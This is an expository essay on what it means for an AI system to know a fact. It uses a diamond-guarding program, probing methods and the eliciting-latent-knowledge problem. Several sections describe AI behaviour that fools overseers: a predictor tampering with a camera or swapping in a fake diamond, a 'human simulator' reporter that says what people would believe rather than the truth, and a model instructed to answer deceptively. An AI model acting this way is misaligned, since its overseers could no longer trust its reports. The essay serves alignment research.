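# Levels of self-knowledge in AI systems: computing a fact and knowing that one holds it

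## Three things that can be meant by saying a system knows

People often say that an AI system "knows" a fact when its internal states hold that information. The word can refer to three conditions, and a system may meet one without meeting all of them. It may compute the fact and act on it with no means of reporting it. It may be able to report the fact and reason from it. It may also hold a record that it holds the fact. The difference matters to anyone who tries to learn what a system knows by asking it, because the system can only answer with what it is able to report.

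### A program that guards a diamond

Suppose a small program guards a diamond in a vault. A scale under the pedestal sends its reading to the program, which sets a register, D, to 1 if the weight matches the diamond's and to 0 if it doesn't. When D falls to 0, the lock routine bolts the doors. The program also has a reporting routine, which answers the owner's typed questions, and a planning routine, which schedules the guards' patrols. In this lock-only version, neither is connected to D. If the owner types "Is the diamond there?", the reporting routine prints "no data", even while the lock routine is bolting the doors because the diamond is gone.

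Now suppose a programmer connects D to the other routines. In this shared version, the owner gets a correct answer, and the planning routine sends guards to the exits when D is 0. A routine written later to work out the insurance premium can read D as well. The programmer has changed only the connections, not the scale, the register or the value in it.

A self-recording version adds one more register, K. The program sets K to 1 when D holds a value and to 0 when D is blank, as it is at start-up before the scale has sent anything. K describes D rather than the diamond, so as long as D holds a reading, K is 1 whether or not the diamond is on the pedestal. The reporting routine uses K to answer the question "Do you have a reading on the diamond?", and the planning routine can use it to send a guard to look when there is no reading.

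These versions give three definitions:

- A fact is *computed* when an internal state of the system tracks it and the system's processing uses that state.
- A computed fact is *accessible* when the system can also report it, reason with it and apply it to new tasks.
- A fact is *self-attributed* when the system also represents that it holds that fact. K does this job. It is a meta-representation, meaning a representation whose content is about another representation of the same system.

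Both halves of the first definition matter. Suppose the scale's cable runs slightly warmer when there is weight on the pedestal. A technician with a thermometer could tell whether the diamond is there, but the warm cable does not count as computing anything because no routine in the program depends on its temperature. Access comes in degrees. A programmer could connect D to the planner but not to the reporting routine.

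These tiers are a way of sorting accounts that neuroscientists, logicians and philosophers developed separately and for different purposes, not a standard division of knowledge. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, argue that the word "consciousness" conflates two computations in the brain. One broadcasts information, making it flexibly available for computation and report, and the other monitors those computations and produces a sense of certainty or error. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) ask for the same two properties in a machine. Logicians who study awareness distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge. In a geometry example from *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), the answer follows from everything an agent implicitly knows, but the agent does not explicitly know the answer because it is unaware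 of one proposition needed to derive it. In philosophy, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) places tacit knowledge of a rule between explicitly representing the rule and merely behaving as the rule describes.

The fit is loose. Implicit knowledge in the logician's sense covers more than what a system computes, because it includes consequences that nobody has worked out and that no internal state has to track. Merely conforming to a rule requires less than computation does. Self-monitoring in Dehaene's sense covers confidence and error, while K registers only whether there is a value.

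### When the record of knowing is wrong

K can fail while everything else works. If a power cut resets K to 0 but leaves D intact, the program prints "no" when asked whether it has a reading. It still prints the right answer when asked whether the diamond is there, and the lock still works. If a thief cuts the cable and D goes blank, but a bug stops K from updating, the program prints that it has a reading when it has none.

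Suppose we add K to the lock-only version and connect K, but not D, to the reporting routine. The program then correctly reports that it has a reading on the diamond, but it cannot print the reading itself. So the levels need not nest. An accessible fact is by definition computed, but a system can represent that it holds a fact it cannot access, or even one it doesn't hold.

K also cannot detect the error that occurs if the thief leaves a lead copy of exactly the right weight. D is then 1, which is false, but K is correctly 1 because D does hold a value. A reliable K therefore gives the owner no assurance about the scale.

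Real systems seem to have something like the separate record. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study of how a language model distinguishes the people and things it has information about from those it doesn't. The mechanism for determining whether the model knows an entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about that entity. If so, the two could disagree, as K and D can.

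The literature on AI uses "self-knowledge" both for access to a fact and for access to the further fact that one holds it, often without distinguishing the two. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) defines it narrowly as "the ability to recognize what one does not know", which is K's function. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses the term to cover a system's abilities, limitations, knowledge, learning processes and behavioural tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes under the term the finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. This shows that the model has access to a fact about itself, but not that it also represents itself as holding that fact. Similarly, a vault program can print its own version number without keeping a register that records that it has one.

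A tester can find out whether the diamond's presence is accessible by asking the program about the diamond. To find out whether it is self-attributed, the tester has to ask whether the program has a reading. Even then, a "yes" does not show that the program keeps a standing record of having one. The shared version, which has no K, could answer correctly by trying to fetch D and checking whether anything came back, in which case it would be making a meta-representation only when asked.

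### Looking for facts inside a language model

Unlike the vault program, a language model has no labeled registers. It is a network that takes in text and computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the network's weights, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the standard picture of the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. The network works through a stack of layers. At each token's position it maintains a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position and often retrieves stored facts.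 Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer *n* is

*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ + *m*ₙ)

where *h*₀ encodes the input token and *a*ₖ and *m*ₖ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer *k* add. Because layers add to the stream, something that an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later, whether or not anything has read it. It is as if every register in the vault program sat on one long cable that all the later routines could tap. Which of them do tap it depends on the weights, so finding a fact in the stream does not settle whether the fact is computed, let alone whether it is accessible (though the J-space, a small part of the activations that is poised to be put into words, is one candidate for where accessible facts sit).

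Researchers usually look for facts in a language model's activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from them. To build a probe for truth, they run the language model on many statements known to be true or false, save the activations *h*, and fit a classifier of the form *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned in training and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on statements outside its training data, someone with access to the activations can decode truth from them.

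A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe may be computing the property itself, or fitting noise. One check for this is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. But a probe can pass that check and still be reading information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

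To establish use, researchers need to change the activations during a run and see what depends on them. In the vault program, they would flip D by hand and watch whether the doors bolt. Two such interventions are common with language models. Ablation removes the component of the activations that the probe reads. If *w* is the probe's direction, the edited activations are *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, and the model continues the run with these. Activation patching copies that component from a run on one input, such as a true statement, into a run on another, such as a false one, and researchers check whether the output changes accordingly. A change in behaviour is evidence of use, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in a second place.

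Experiments show that what a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching at the objects' positions flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a fact is missing.

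In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to answer deceptively about factual statements. They then broke a successful truth probe into parts using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses activations as a sum of learned features). Of the 200 features that lined up best with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of those 22 flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%, although removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading the most. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also have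 some effect on the answer. The study covers only one probe on one model, but in this case a high accuracy score would not have shown which parts of the probe's reading mattered to the output.

Even a clean intervention establishes only the first level. Flipping D and watching the doors bolt shows that the lock uses D, but not whether the reporting routine can read it.

### The SmartVault and eliciting latent knowledge

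The diamond comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. In it, an AI protects a diamond by operating a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. At the system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches over action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some produce a good-looking video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

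The natural remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope its answers stay honest in the hard ones. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check the answer.

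Two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human has just one for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets the human's variable to match. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the video alone. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, both answer that the diamond is on the pedestal when the video is accurate. If the video shows a diamond that is actually gone, the human simulator still answers that it is there, while the direct translator answers that it is not.

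An honest reporter and a human simulator give identical answers on the easy cases, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies the mistakes. Better labels help only partly. Developers could have a person plan the tampering and label the result, since the planner knows what an onlooker would miss. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough human would match those labels too, and it would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

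Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that "latent" should mean latent for whoever is asking. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser-scanner data, but the drone's guesses about the shapes around it can be far better because the operator cannot interpret the raw points. They also prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

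All of this assumes that the predictor knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, and their working definition depends largely on what the model's computation tracks and uses. They argue that the predictor could not have forecast what the camera would show after the tampering unless its calculations had included the tampering. This argument does not require the predictor to be able to report the tampering or to have any record that it holds the fact.

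## The view that computing the fact is enough

The argument that the predictor must know about the tampering relies on ascribing knowledge from outside. An observer works out what a system's internal states must track for the system to succeed as it does, then credits it with knowing those things. On this view, a system knows *p* if one of its internal states tracks *p* and its success depends on that tracking. By this standard, the lock-only vault program knows whether the diamond is on the pedestal, even though it prints "no data" for anyone who asks.

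The best argument for the view is that it explains and predicts behaviour. Once the owner learns that the lock uses D and that D tracks the diamond, she can predict that the doors will bolt after a theft through the ceiling, or by some method nobody has thought of. These predictions don't change if she learns that the reporting routine has no connection to D. If she is worried about what a system might do, a fact that it acts on but can't report matters at least as much as one it can report.

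Friedl and colleagues give an example of how success can reveal what a system tracks. An AI answers questions about the weather using measurements from one station, and its developers score the answers against another station. Then the first station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the AI learns of the fault and performs optimally, it stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is. If it keeps scoring well through many changes like this, the natural explanation is that it tracks the wind and not just the gauge.

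Computer scientists have ascribed knowledge to things much simpler than AI systems. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) find it useful to think of wires as agents who know facts when analysing a complicated system, though they admit this may seem strange.

Many philosophers would want more than this. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people to rate five definitions of knowledge from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement.

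| Someone knows a fact when… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it is true and they believe it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| it is true, they believe it and they have a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| they know it, and no further analysis is possible | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| they reach it through intellectual virtue, by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
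| they believe it and the belief helps them predict correctly | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The last definition is the closest to the view that computing is enough, and most of the philosophers rejected it. That is only weak evidence against the view, because Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the survey made some respondents think that all knowledge has to serve a user's goal. The two groups also differed on whether language models know things now (11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists thought so) or could in theory (24% and 55%).

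### The criteria in the ELK report

Christiano and colleagues need some notion of knowledge because a solution to ELK must never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't claim to have a formal definition of knowledge.

Suppose that in the SmartVault a thief replaces the camera feed with old footage, and the predictor correctly forecasts the old footage. Someone asks whether the feed is live. The reporter answers "yes" and the right answer is "no". The criteria are then as follows:

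1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, which they call *Z*. Here *Z* is whether the feed is live. They contrast this with questions about miasma, put to an AI that knows about viruses by people who don't. The concept of miasma is too thin for many of those questions to have a clear answer.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" are, but two estimates of the diamond's weight that differ by less than the scale's error are not.
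3. *Z* has observable effects that people roughly understand. People understand that old footage won't show a guard who has just walked in.
4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can check, if doing so lowered its loss (the error score that training minimises). This rules out a wrong answer that comes from misunderstanding the question.
5. *Z* matters to the loss. The best forecast is old footage if the feed has been replaced and the present room if it hasn't.
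6. Some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with *Z*, and this correlation is causally responsible for the AI's lower loss.
7. On this particular input, the same feature makes the AI's output score much better than it would have if the wrong answer had been right. A forecast of old footage scores well because the thief replaced the feed, and would have scored badly if the feed had been live.

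Most of the criteria on the list exclude misunderstandings and borderline cases. This is a view about computing because of the criterion about a feature of the computation. That criterion combines a correlation with a causal claim, and the causal claim rules out the warm cable.

The criteria can also hold for one fact and fail for another that seems to go with it. Once the old footage is running, the camera shows the same thing whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so the predictor's forecast would score equally well either way. The criterion about this particular input therefore fails for whether the diamond is on the pedestal, even though it holds for the feed. Training a predictor only to forecast video may not reward it for working out what happened to the diamond after the camera stopped showing the room.

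That failure wouldn't prove that the predictor is ignorant of the theft, because Christiano and colleagues say they aren't offering the criteria as necessary conditions for knowledge. They don't treat them as sufficient either, since they can imagine a case that satisfies all seven where, intuitively, the model still didn't know that the other answer was better. They use the criteria as evidence when arguing about a proposed training method, and leave the final decision to human judgment. They think this is good enough for now because existing methods fail in cases where there is little doubt about what the model knew.

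### Truth-tracking and the falling domino

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more general account of tracking. In its simplest form, someone knows *p* if:

1. *p* is true;
2. they believe *p*;
3. if *p* were false, they would not believe *p*;
4. if *p* were true, they would believe *p*.

In this account, the conditions about what someone would believe replace justification. Fierro and colleagues attach Nozick's name to justified true belief, so their survey did not test this account. For the vault program, "believes that the diamond is there" becomes "D is 1". The program tracks the diamond because D would be 0 if a thief took it, and would still be 1 in slightly different circumstances with the diamond still there.

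Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested using truth-tracking for ELK, with a change to how we read "would". In his example, a predictor sees someone push over the first domino in a chain and knows that nothing will interfere. It seems obvious that the predictor knows the last domino will fall. But if we check the third condition by reaching in and holding the last domino up, the predictor still expects it to fall, because it has the same information as before. On this reading of the counterfactual, the predictor didn't know that the last domino would fall.

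Demski's remedy is to use conditional probabilities. Instead of forcing *p* to be false, we look at the cases in which it is false and ask how often the system believes it anyway. Take 1,000 runs with the dominoes, in half of which someone pushes the first one, and suppose that the chain jams in one of those 500. The predictor expects the last domino to fall in exactly the 500 runs with a push. Then

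P(expects a fall | it falls) = 499/499 = 1

P(does not expect a fall | it does not fall) = 500/501 ≈ 0.998

In nearly all the runs where the last domino stays up, nobody pushed the first, and the predictor gets those runs right. It therefore tracks the fall very well.

A defender of Nozick could answer that the example works only against counterfactuals understood as interventions. In ordinary speech we might say, "If the last domino hadn't fallen, that would have been because nobody pushed the first", and on that reading the predictor passes. But it is often unclear how far back a counterfactual should change the past. Conditional probabilities avoid that question, and someone with enough runs can estimate them.

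For ELK, Demski merges the third and fourth conditions into a requirement that *p* correlate highly with the reporter's saying *p*. He argues that such a correlation is necessary and sufficient for us to trust the reporter. But a correlation is always relative to a range of cases, and a human simulator would pass this test on the easy ones. Demski warns that correlation in training must be distinguished from correlation after the whole system is deployed.

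### Knowledge as what a state rules out

Logicians have a definition of knowledge that uses neither belief nor probability. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) distinguish two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. One is to look for data structures that encode the fact, such as formulas in a database. They adopt the other, which is to consider what information the machine's state carries, in whatever form.

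They describe a system by its *global states*. Each global state consists of a state of the environment and a *local state* for every component:

*s* = ⟨*e*, *l*₁, …, *l*ₙ⟩

Two global states of a system are indistinguishable to a component if its local state is the same in both. The component knows *p* in a global state *s* if *p* is true in every global state of the system indistinguishable to it from *s*.

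One of their examples has two robots, Alice and Bob, and a communication line that may be down. Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" and it arrives. Bob could not be in the state of having received it if the line were down, so he knows that the line is up. Alice's state after sending is the same whether the line is up or down, so she doesn't know. The definition doesn't require Bob to have drawn any conclusion about the line.

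The definition considers only local states because, as Halpern and Moses (1990) point out, a processor's actions can depend only on its local information. If two global states give the vault program the same local state, then, leaving aside random choices, it cannot bolt the doors in one and leave them open in the other. The definition therefore sets an upper limit on the facts that a component can use to guide its actions.

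For the lock-only program, suppose that the scale is accurate and has sent a reading, and that only the diamond and the light in the vault vary. The program's local state is just D.

| Global state | Diamond | Light | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | present | on | 1 |
| *s*₂ | present | off | 1 |
| *s*₃ | absent | on | 0 |
| *s*₄ | absent | off | 0 |

Suppose the actual state is *s*₁. The program can't distinguish it from *s*₂, where D is also 1. The diamond is present in both, so the program knows that it is present. The light is on in only one of them, so the program doesn't know that the light is on.

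This verdict depends on which states we put in the table. If we add a state *s*₅, in which a lead copy of the right weight has replaced the diamond, D is 1 there too. Then in *s*₁ the program no longer knows that the diamond is present, however unlikely *s*₅ is. In *s*₃ and *s*₄ it still knows that the diamond is absent. On Demski's version of truth-tracking, a very rare lead copy would barely change the correlation. The logical definition suits an engineer who must guarantee that a system works in every case she has allowed for. It suits a language model less well, because nobody can list the situations the model might meet, and almost any internal state could occur in some situation where the fact is false.

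### How the program comes to know that it knows

Logicians usually write K for "knows", but since K is already a register in the vault program, let Know(*p*) mean that the program knows *p*. Positive introspection, or KK, is the principle that whoever knows *p* knows that they know *p*:

if Know(*p*), then Know(Know(*p*)).

The definition guarantees this for every component of every system. The proof is short:

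1. Suppose Know(*p*) holds in a global state *s*. Then *p* is true in every global state with the same local state as *s*.
2. Take any global state *t* with the same local state as *s*. To show that Know(*p*) holds in *t*, take any global state *u* with the same local state as *t*.
3. Then *u* also has the same local state as *s*, so *p* is true in *u*.
4. Since *u* could be any state indistinguishable from *t*, Know(*p*) holds in *t*.
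5. Since *t* could be any state indistinguishable from *s*, Know(Know(*p*)) holds in *s*.

In both *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the table, the program knows that the diamond is present. Those are the only states it can't tell apart from *s*₁, so in *s*₁ it also knows that it knows. We can repeat this argument as often as we like, which gives a program with a single register endless levels of knowledge about its own knowledge.

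The proof relies only on the fact that having the same local state is transitive: if *s* matches *t* and *t* matches *u*, then *s* matches *u*. (Timothy Williamson's argument against KK concerns knowers who discriminate imprecisely, for whom the corresponding step can fail.) A similar proof gives negative introspection, the principle that whoever doesn't know *p* knows that they don't. The vault program never knows whether the light is on, so it always knows that it doesn't know, even though nothing in the program concerns the light. Fagin and colleagues show that this notion of knowledge satisfies S5, a standard logic that includes both principles.

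None of this needs a meta-representation. The lock-only program satisfies KK even though it has no register that describes D. In the self-recording version, the power cut resets register K to 0 but leaves D at 1. If the diamond is present in every global state with those two values, then according to the logic the program knows that the diamond is there and knows that it knows, even though K is wrong.

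In this logic, Know(Know(*p*)) means only that Know(*p*) is true in every global state compatible with the program's local state. This is a fact about how the global states group together, and the person analysing the system establishes it, so KK does not express self-representation. Fagin and colleagues call their notion of knowledge external for this reason, and state that a process cannot answer questions based on it. The lecture slides *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* add that agents need not compute their knowledge. The definition requires even less than the view that computing is enough, because it counts as knowledge even information that no part of the system uses.

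### Too many consequences

An obvious objection to the logical definition is that it makes every agent *logically omniscient*. If *q* is true in every global state where *p* is true, then any agent that knows *p* also knows *q*. Suppose the vault program stores a 600-digit serial number for the diamond that is the product of two large primes. The number's factors are the same in every global state, so by this definition the program knows them, even if no existing computer could find them in a reasonable time.

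A strict definition of knowledge as true belief requires a system to believe everything that follows from a belief and nothing that contradicts it. Real systems don't meet this standard. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the strict definition the model doesn't know that they are. On the definition in terms of correct predictions it does, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right almost every time. The example shows how much the strict definition requires, but it used only a handful of questions and didn't measure how often models contradict themselves.

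The same problem affects one of Demski's ideas for ELK. He suggests answering a question *X* by computing P(*X* | trace), the probability of *X* given a complete record of the predictor's computation. If an ideal reasoner supplies the probabilities, the answers could reveal remote consequences of a plan, including ones the predictor never worked out. The reporter only has to know what the predictor knows, and Demski doesn't see how to specify a reasoner with exactly the right amount of ignorance. Awareness logic is an attempt to limit what agents know explicitly, but it does so by adding a condition to the information they carry.

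### Information in an unusable form

Under the definition, the form in which a system holds information also makes no difference to what it knows. Suppose we replace each possible local state of a program with a different code word. Two global states now share a code word exactly when they used to share a local state. The program therefore knows exactly what it knew before, however hard the code is to break, and a scrambled register that no routine can decode counts as much as D does.

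Defenders of the view can answer both objections by requiring causal use, meaning that information counts as known only if the system's success depends on the correlation between its state and the fact. The serial number's digits may help the program print the right label, but no routine does any better because of what the factors are, so the program doesn't compute the factors. Likewise, the information in the code words counts as known only if some routine can work with them, for example if the lock decodes them itself and bolts the doors at the right times.

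This reply does not require the system to use the questioner's concepts. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to possible histories of every cell, while the people questioning it think in terms of moving objects. To say how likely an object is to be at some location, an honest reporter must add up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The predictor may have no variable for the object, but its forecasts depend on getting those cells right, so it can reasonably be said to compute where the object is, while the reporter only translates. If the reporter instead had to run a long simulation that the predictor had never run, the reporter would be the one computing the answer. Some cases will fall in between, and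 causal use gives no exact boundary.

Truth-tracking offers a separate way to avoid omniscience. Suppose there is no lead copy anywhere near the vault. If the diamond were gone, the pedestal would be empty and D would be 0, so the program tracks the diamond's presence. The diamond's presence implies that no lead copy is standing in its place. But the program doesn't track this second fact, because D would still be 1 if a lead copy were there. Nozick's conditions thus allow a system to know something without knowing everything that follows from it. They also have the odd-sounding consequence that the program knows the diamond is there but doesn't know that it isn't a lead copy.

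Neither causal use nor tracking can distinguish facts that are true in exactly the same circumstances. D tracks whether the diamond is present, but it tracks equally well the combined fact that the diamond is present and 1,009 is prime. The lock's success depends equally on both facts, and no intervention can distinguish them, because neither can be true while the other is false. A defender could say that they are the same fact under two descriptions. This is plausible for the vault program, but less plausible for a system that can do arithmetic, which might use the fact about the diamond long before it works out that 1,009 is prime. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by considering questions about things in the world with observable effects. Demski also wants to elicit mathematical knowledge, so he can't avoid it that way.

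## The view that the fact must also be accessible

If computing a fact is enough for knowing it, the lock-only vault program and the shared version know the same thing about the diamond, although only the shared version can answer the owner's questions about it. According to a more demanding view, this difference matters because a state counts as knowledge only if the rest of the system can use it.

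Another argument for the more demanding view is that it helps with prediction. To predict how the program will handle a new task, the owner needs to know which routines can read D, not just that the lock uses it. The lock can respond to the diamond's absence only by bolting the doors, but a planner that can read D can have the exits guarded tonight and cancel next month's exhibition.

### States that feed belief without being beliefs

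Human minds seem to contain many states like the D of the lock-only program. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls them *subdoxastic* states, meaning psychological states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He gives three examples:

- Speakers can classify new sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with impressive consistency, but they can't say how they do it. Stich supposes that some of their mental states store information about the grammar.
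- The psychologist Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could report only the apparent depth.
- E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that one, but they generally couldn't identify any difference between the pictures.

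Stich argues that such states lack two features of beliefs, access to consciousness and *inferential integration*. People can normally report what they believe, and become aware of it when they turn their attention to it. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, in that almost any belief can combine with others to produce almost any further belief. Suppose a linguist and an ordinary speaker both believe that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If the linguist also believes that the rule is part of English grammar, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker won't draw that conclusion if her language system merely stores the rule.

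The isolation also keeps information from getting in. If a trustworthy person told a viewer in Julesz's experiment that the dots had shifted, she could come to believe it, but her visual system would probably not enter the state that registers a shift. Likewise, nothing the owner types into the lock-only program changes D.

Stich's argument is about belief, so it bears on knowledge only if knowing requires believing, as Nozick's account and many others assume. The philosopher Gilbert Harman resisted the distinction. He argued that we use the stimulation of our retinas to infer how far away things are, that we make inferences only from beliefs, and that retinal stimulations are therefore beliefs. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also points out that Harman has trouble saying what these beliefs are about, since an ordinary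 perceiver has no opinions about her retinas. Stich doesn't think the dispute is just about words. If we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason from, because those would still work differently.

As an exception, Stich thinks we might still call a state a belief if some mechanism actively blocks the person's access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. Suppose a programmer gives the shared version a filter that replaces every answer about the diamond with "no data". Its replies now match those of the lock-only version, but its planner still sends guards to the exits when the diamond disappears. A tester who relied only on the replies would mistake the filter's effect for a lack of access.

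Someone could also report a fact without being disposed to reason from it. A blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but isn't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. Stich suspects it is no accident that the two abilities usually go together in people, but he doesn't explain why they do.

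### Access consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, builds on Stich's account of inference to define *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious if having it makes a representation of its content:

1. ready for use as a premise in reasoning;
2. ready for the rational control of action;
3. ready for the rational control of speech.

The three conditions are together sufficient, but Block doesn't regard the third as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He still thinks the ability to report a state is often the best practical guide to whether it is access-conscious.

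Block's main example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When shown a line there and asked to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably. Block doesn't count this as access, because the patient can't use the line's direction as a premise until he hears his own guess and believes it. Block tentatively suggests that a specialised part of the visual system has the information and can influence the response directly, but that damage has cut its connection to the system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. The lock-only program has the same structure.

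Trying to access a fact may even make it harder to use. Block discusses patients who can read only letter by letter but can often guess something about words that appear too briefly for them to spell out. In one experiment, these patients guessed better after seeing a word for a quarter of a second than after seeing it for two seconds. Perhaps the longer exposure gave them time to try to read the word instead of guessing. If so, asking someone for a considered answer can hide a fact that their quick responses would reveal.

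Access consciousness is separate from experience. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that the thought that there is a horizontal line in his blind field comes to him without any visual experience. He has access to the line's direction, and the view in this section requires only this kind of access when the question is what a system knows. A state can also be accessible at one time and not at another, because accessibility depends on the role its content can play in the system at the time.

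### Adding awareness to information

Logicians drew a similar distinction because their standard definition made every agent logically omniscient, meaning that it believed everything that followed from its beliefs. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) wrote that nobody had adequately characterised the kind of belief researchers mean when they speak of a "knowledge base". He separated explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them.

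Levesque evaluates explicit beliefs in *situations* rather than possible worlds, so that an agent needn't explicitly believe everything that follows from its explicit beliefs. Unlike a possible world, a situation can leave a sentence without a truth value, or make it both true and false. Suppose an agent explicitly believes "the diamond is there" and "either the diamond is not there or the scale is loaded". In any possible world where both sentences are true, the scale is loaded. But in a situation where "the diamond is there" is both true and false, both sentences are true whether or not the scale is loaded, so the agent needn't explicitly believe that it is. Contradictory situations are a strange way to describe someone who just hasn't thought of the conclusion, though.

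Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed something more direct. One of the logics in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that became standard, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness:

Explicit(*p*) if and only if Know(*p*) and Aware(*p*).

Here Know(*p*) means the same as before, and Aware(*p*) means that *p* is in a set of sentences that the modeler assigns to the agent.

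For example, suppose the smaller of the two factors of the diamond's serial number ends in 3. The program implicitly knows this, but if the sentence stating it isn't in the program's awareness set, the program doesn't explicitly know it, which seems right.

But now the owner types, "Does the smaller factor end in 3?" If being aware of a sentence just means being able to consider it, the program may now be aware of this one, and by the definition it would then have explicit knowledge of an answer it can't work out. We could avoid this by leaving the sentence out of the awareness set because the program can't work it out. Fagin and Halpern's logic allows that, since the set can contain any sentences. The awareness operator then records that the program lacks access but doesn't explain why. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, similarly say these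 models are best interpreted from an outside modeller's perspective.

A logic published in December 2025 corrects a related fault in Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, show the fault with the geometry example mentioned earlier, in which two students must answer "Is angle *x* 30 degrees?" Both implicitly know every theorem they need, but the second student isn't aware of the theorem about exterior angles, and so misses one intermediate result. She is aware of the sentence "Angle *x* is 30 degrees", since she has to answer a question about it, and she implicitly knows that it is true. By Fagin and Halpern's definition she therefore explicitly knows the answer, even though she can't derive it.

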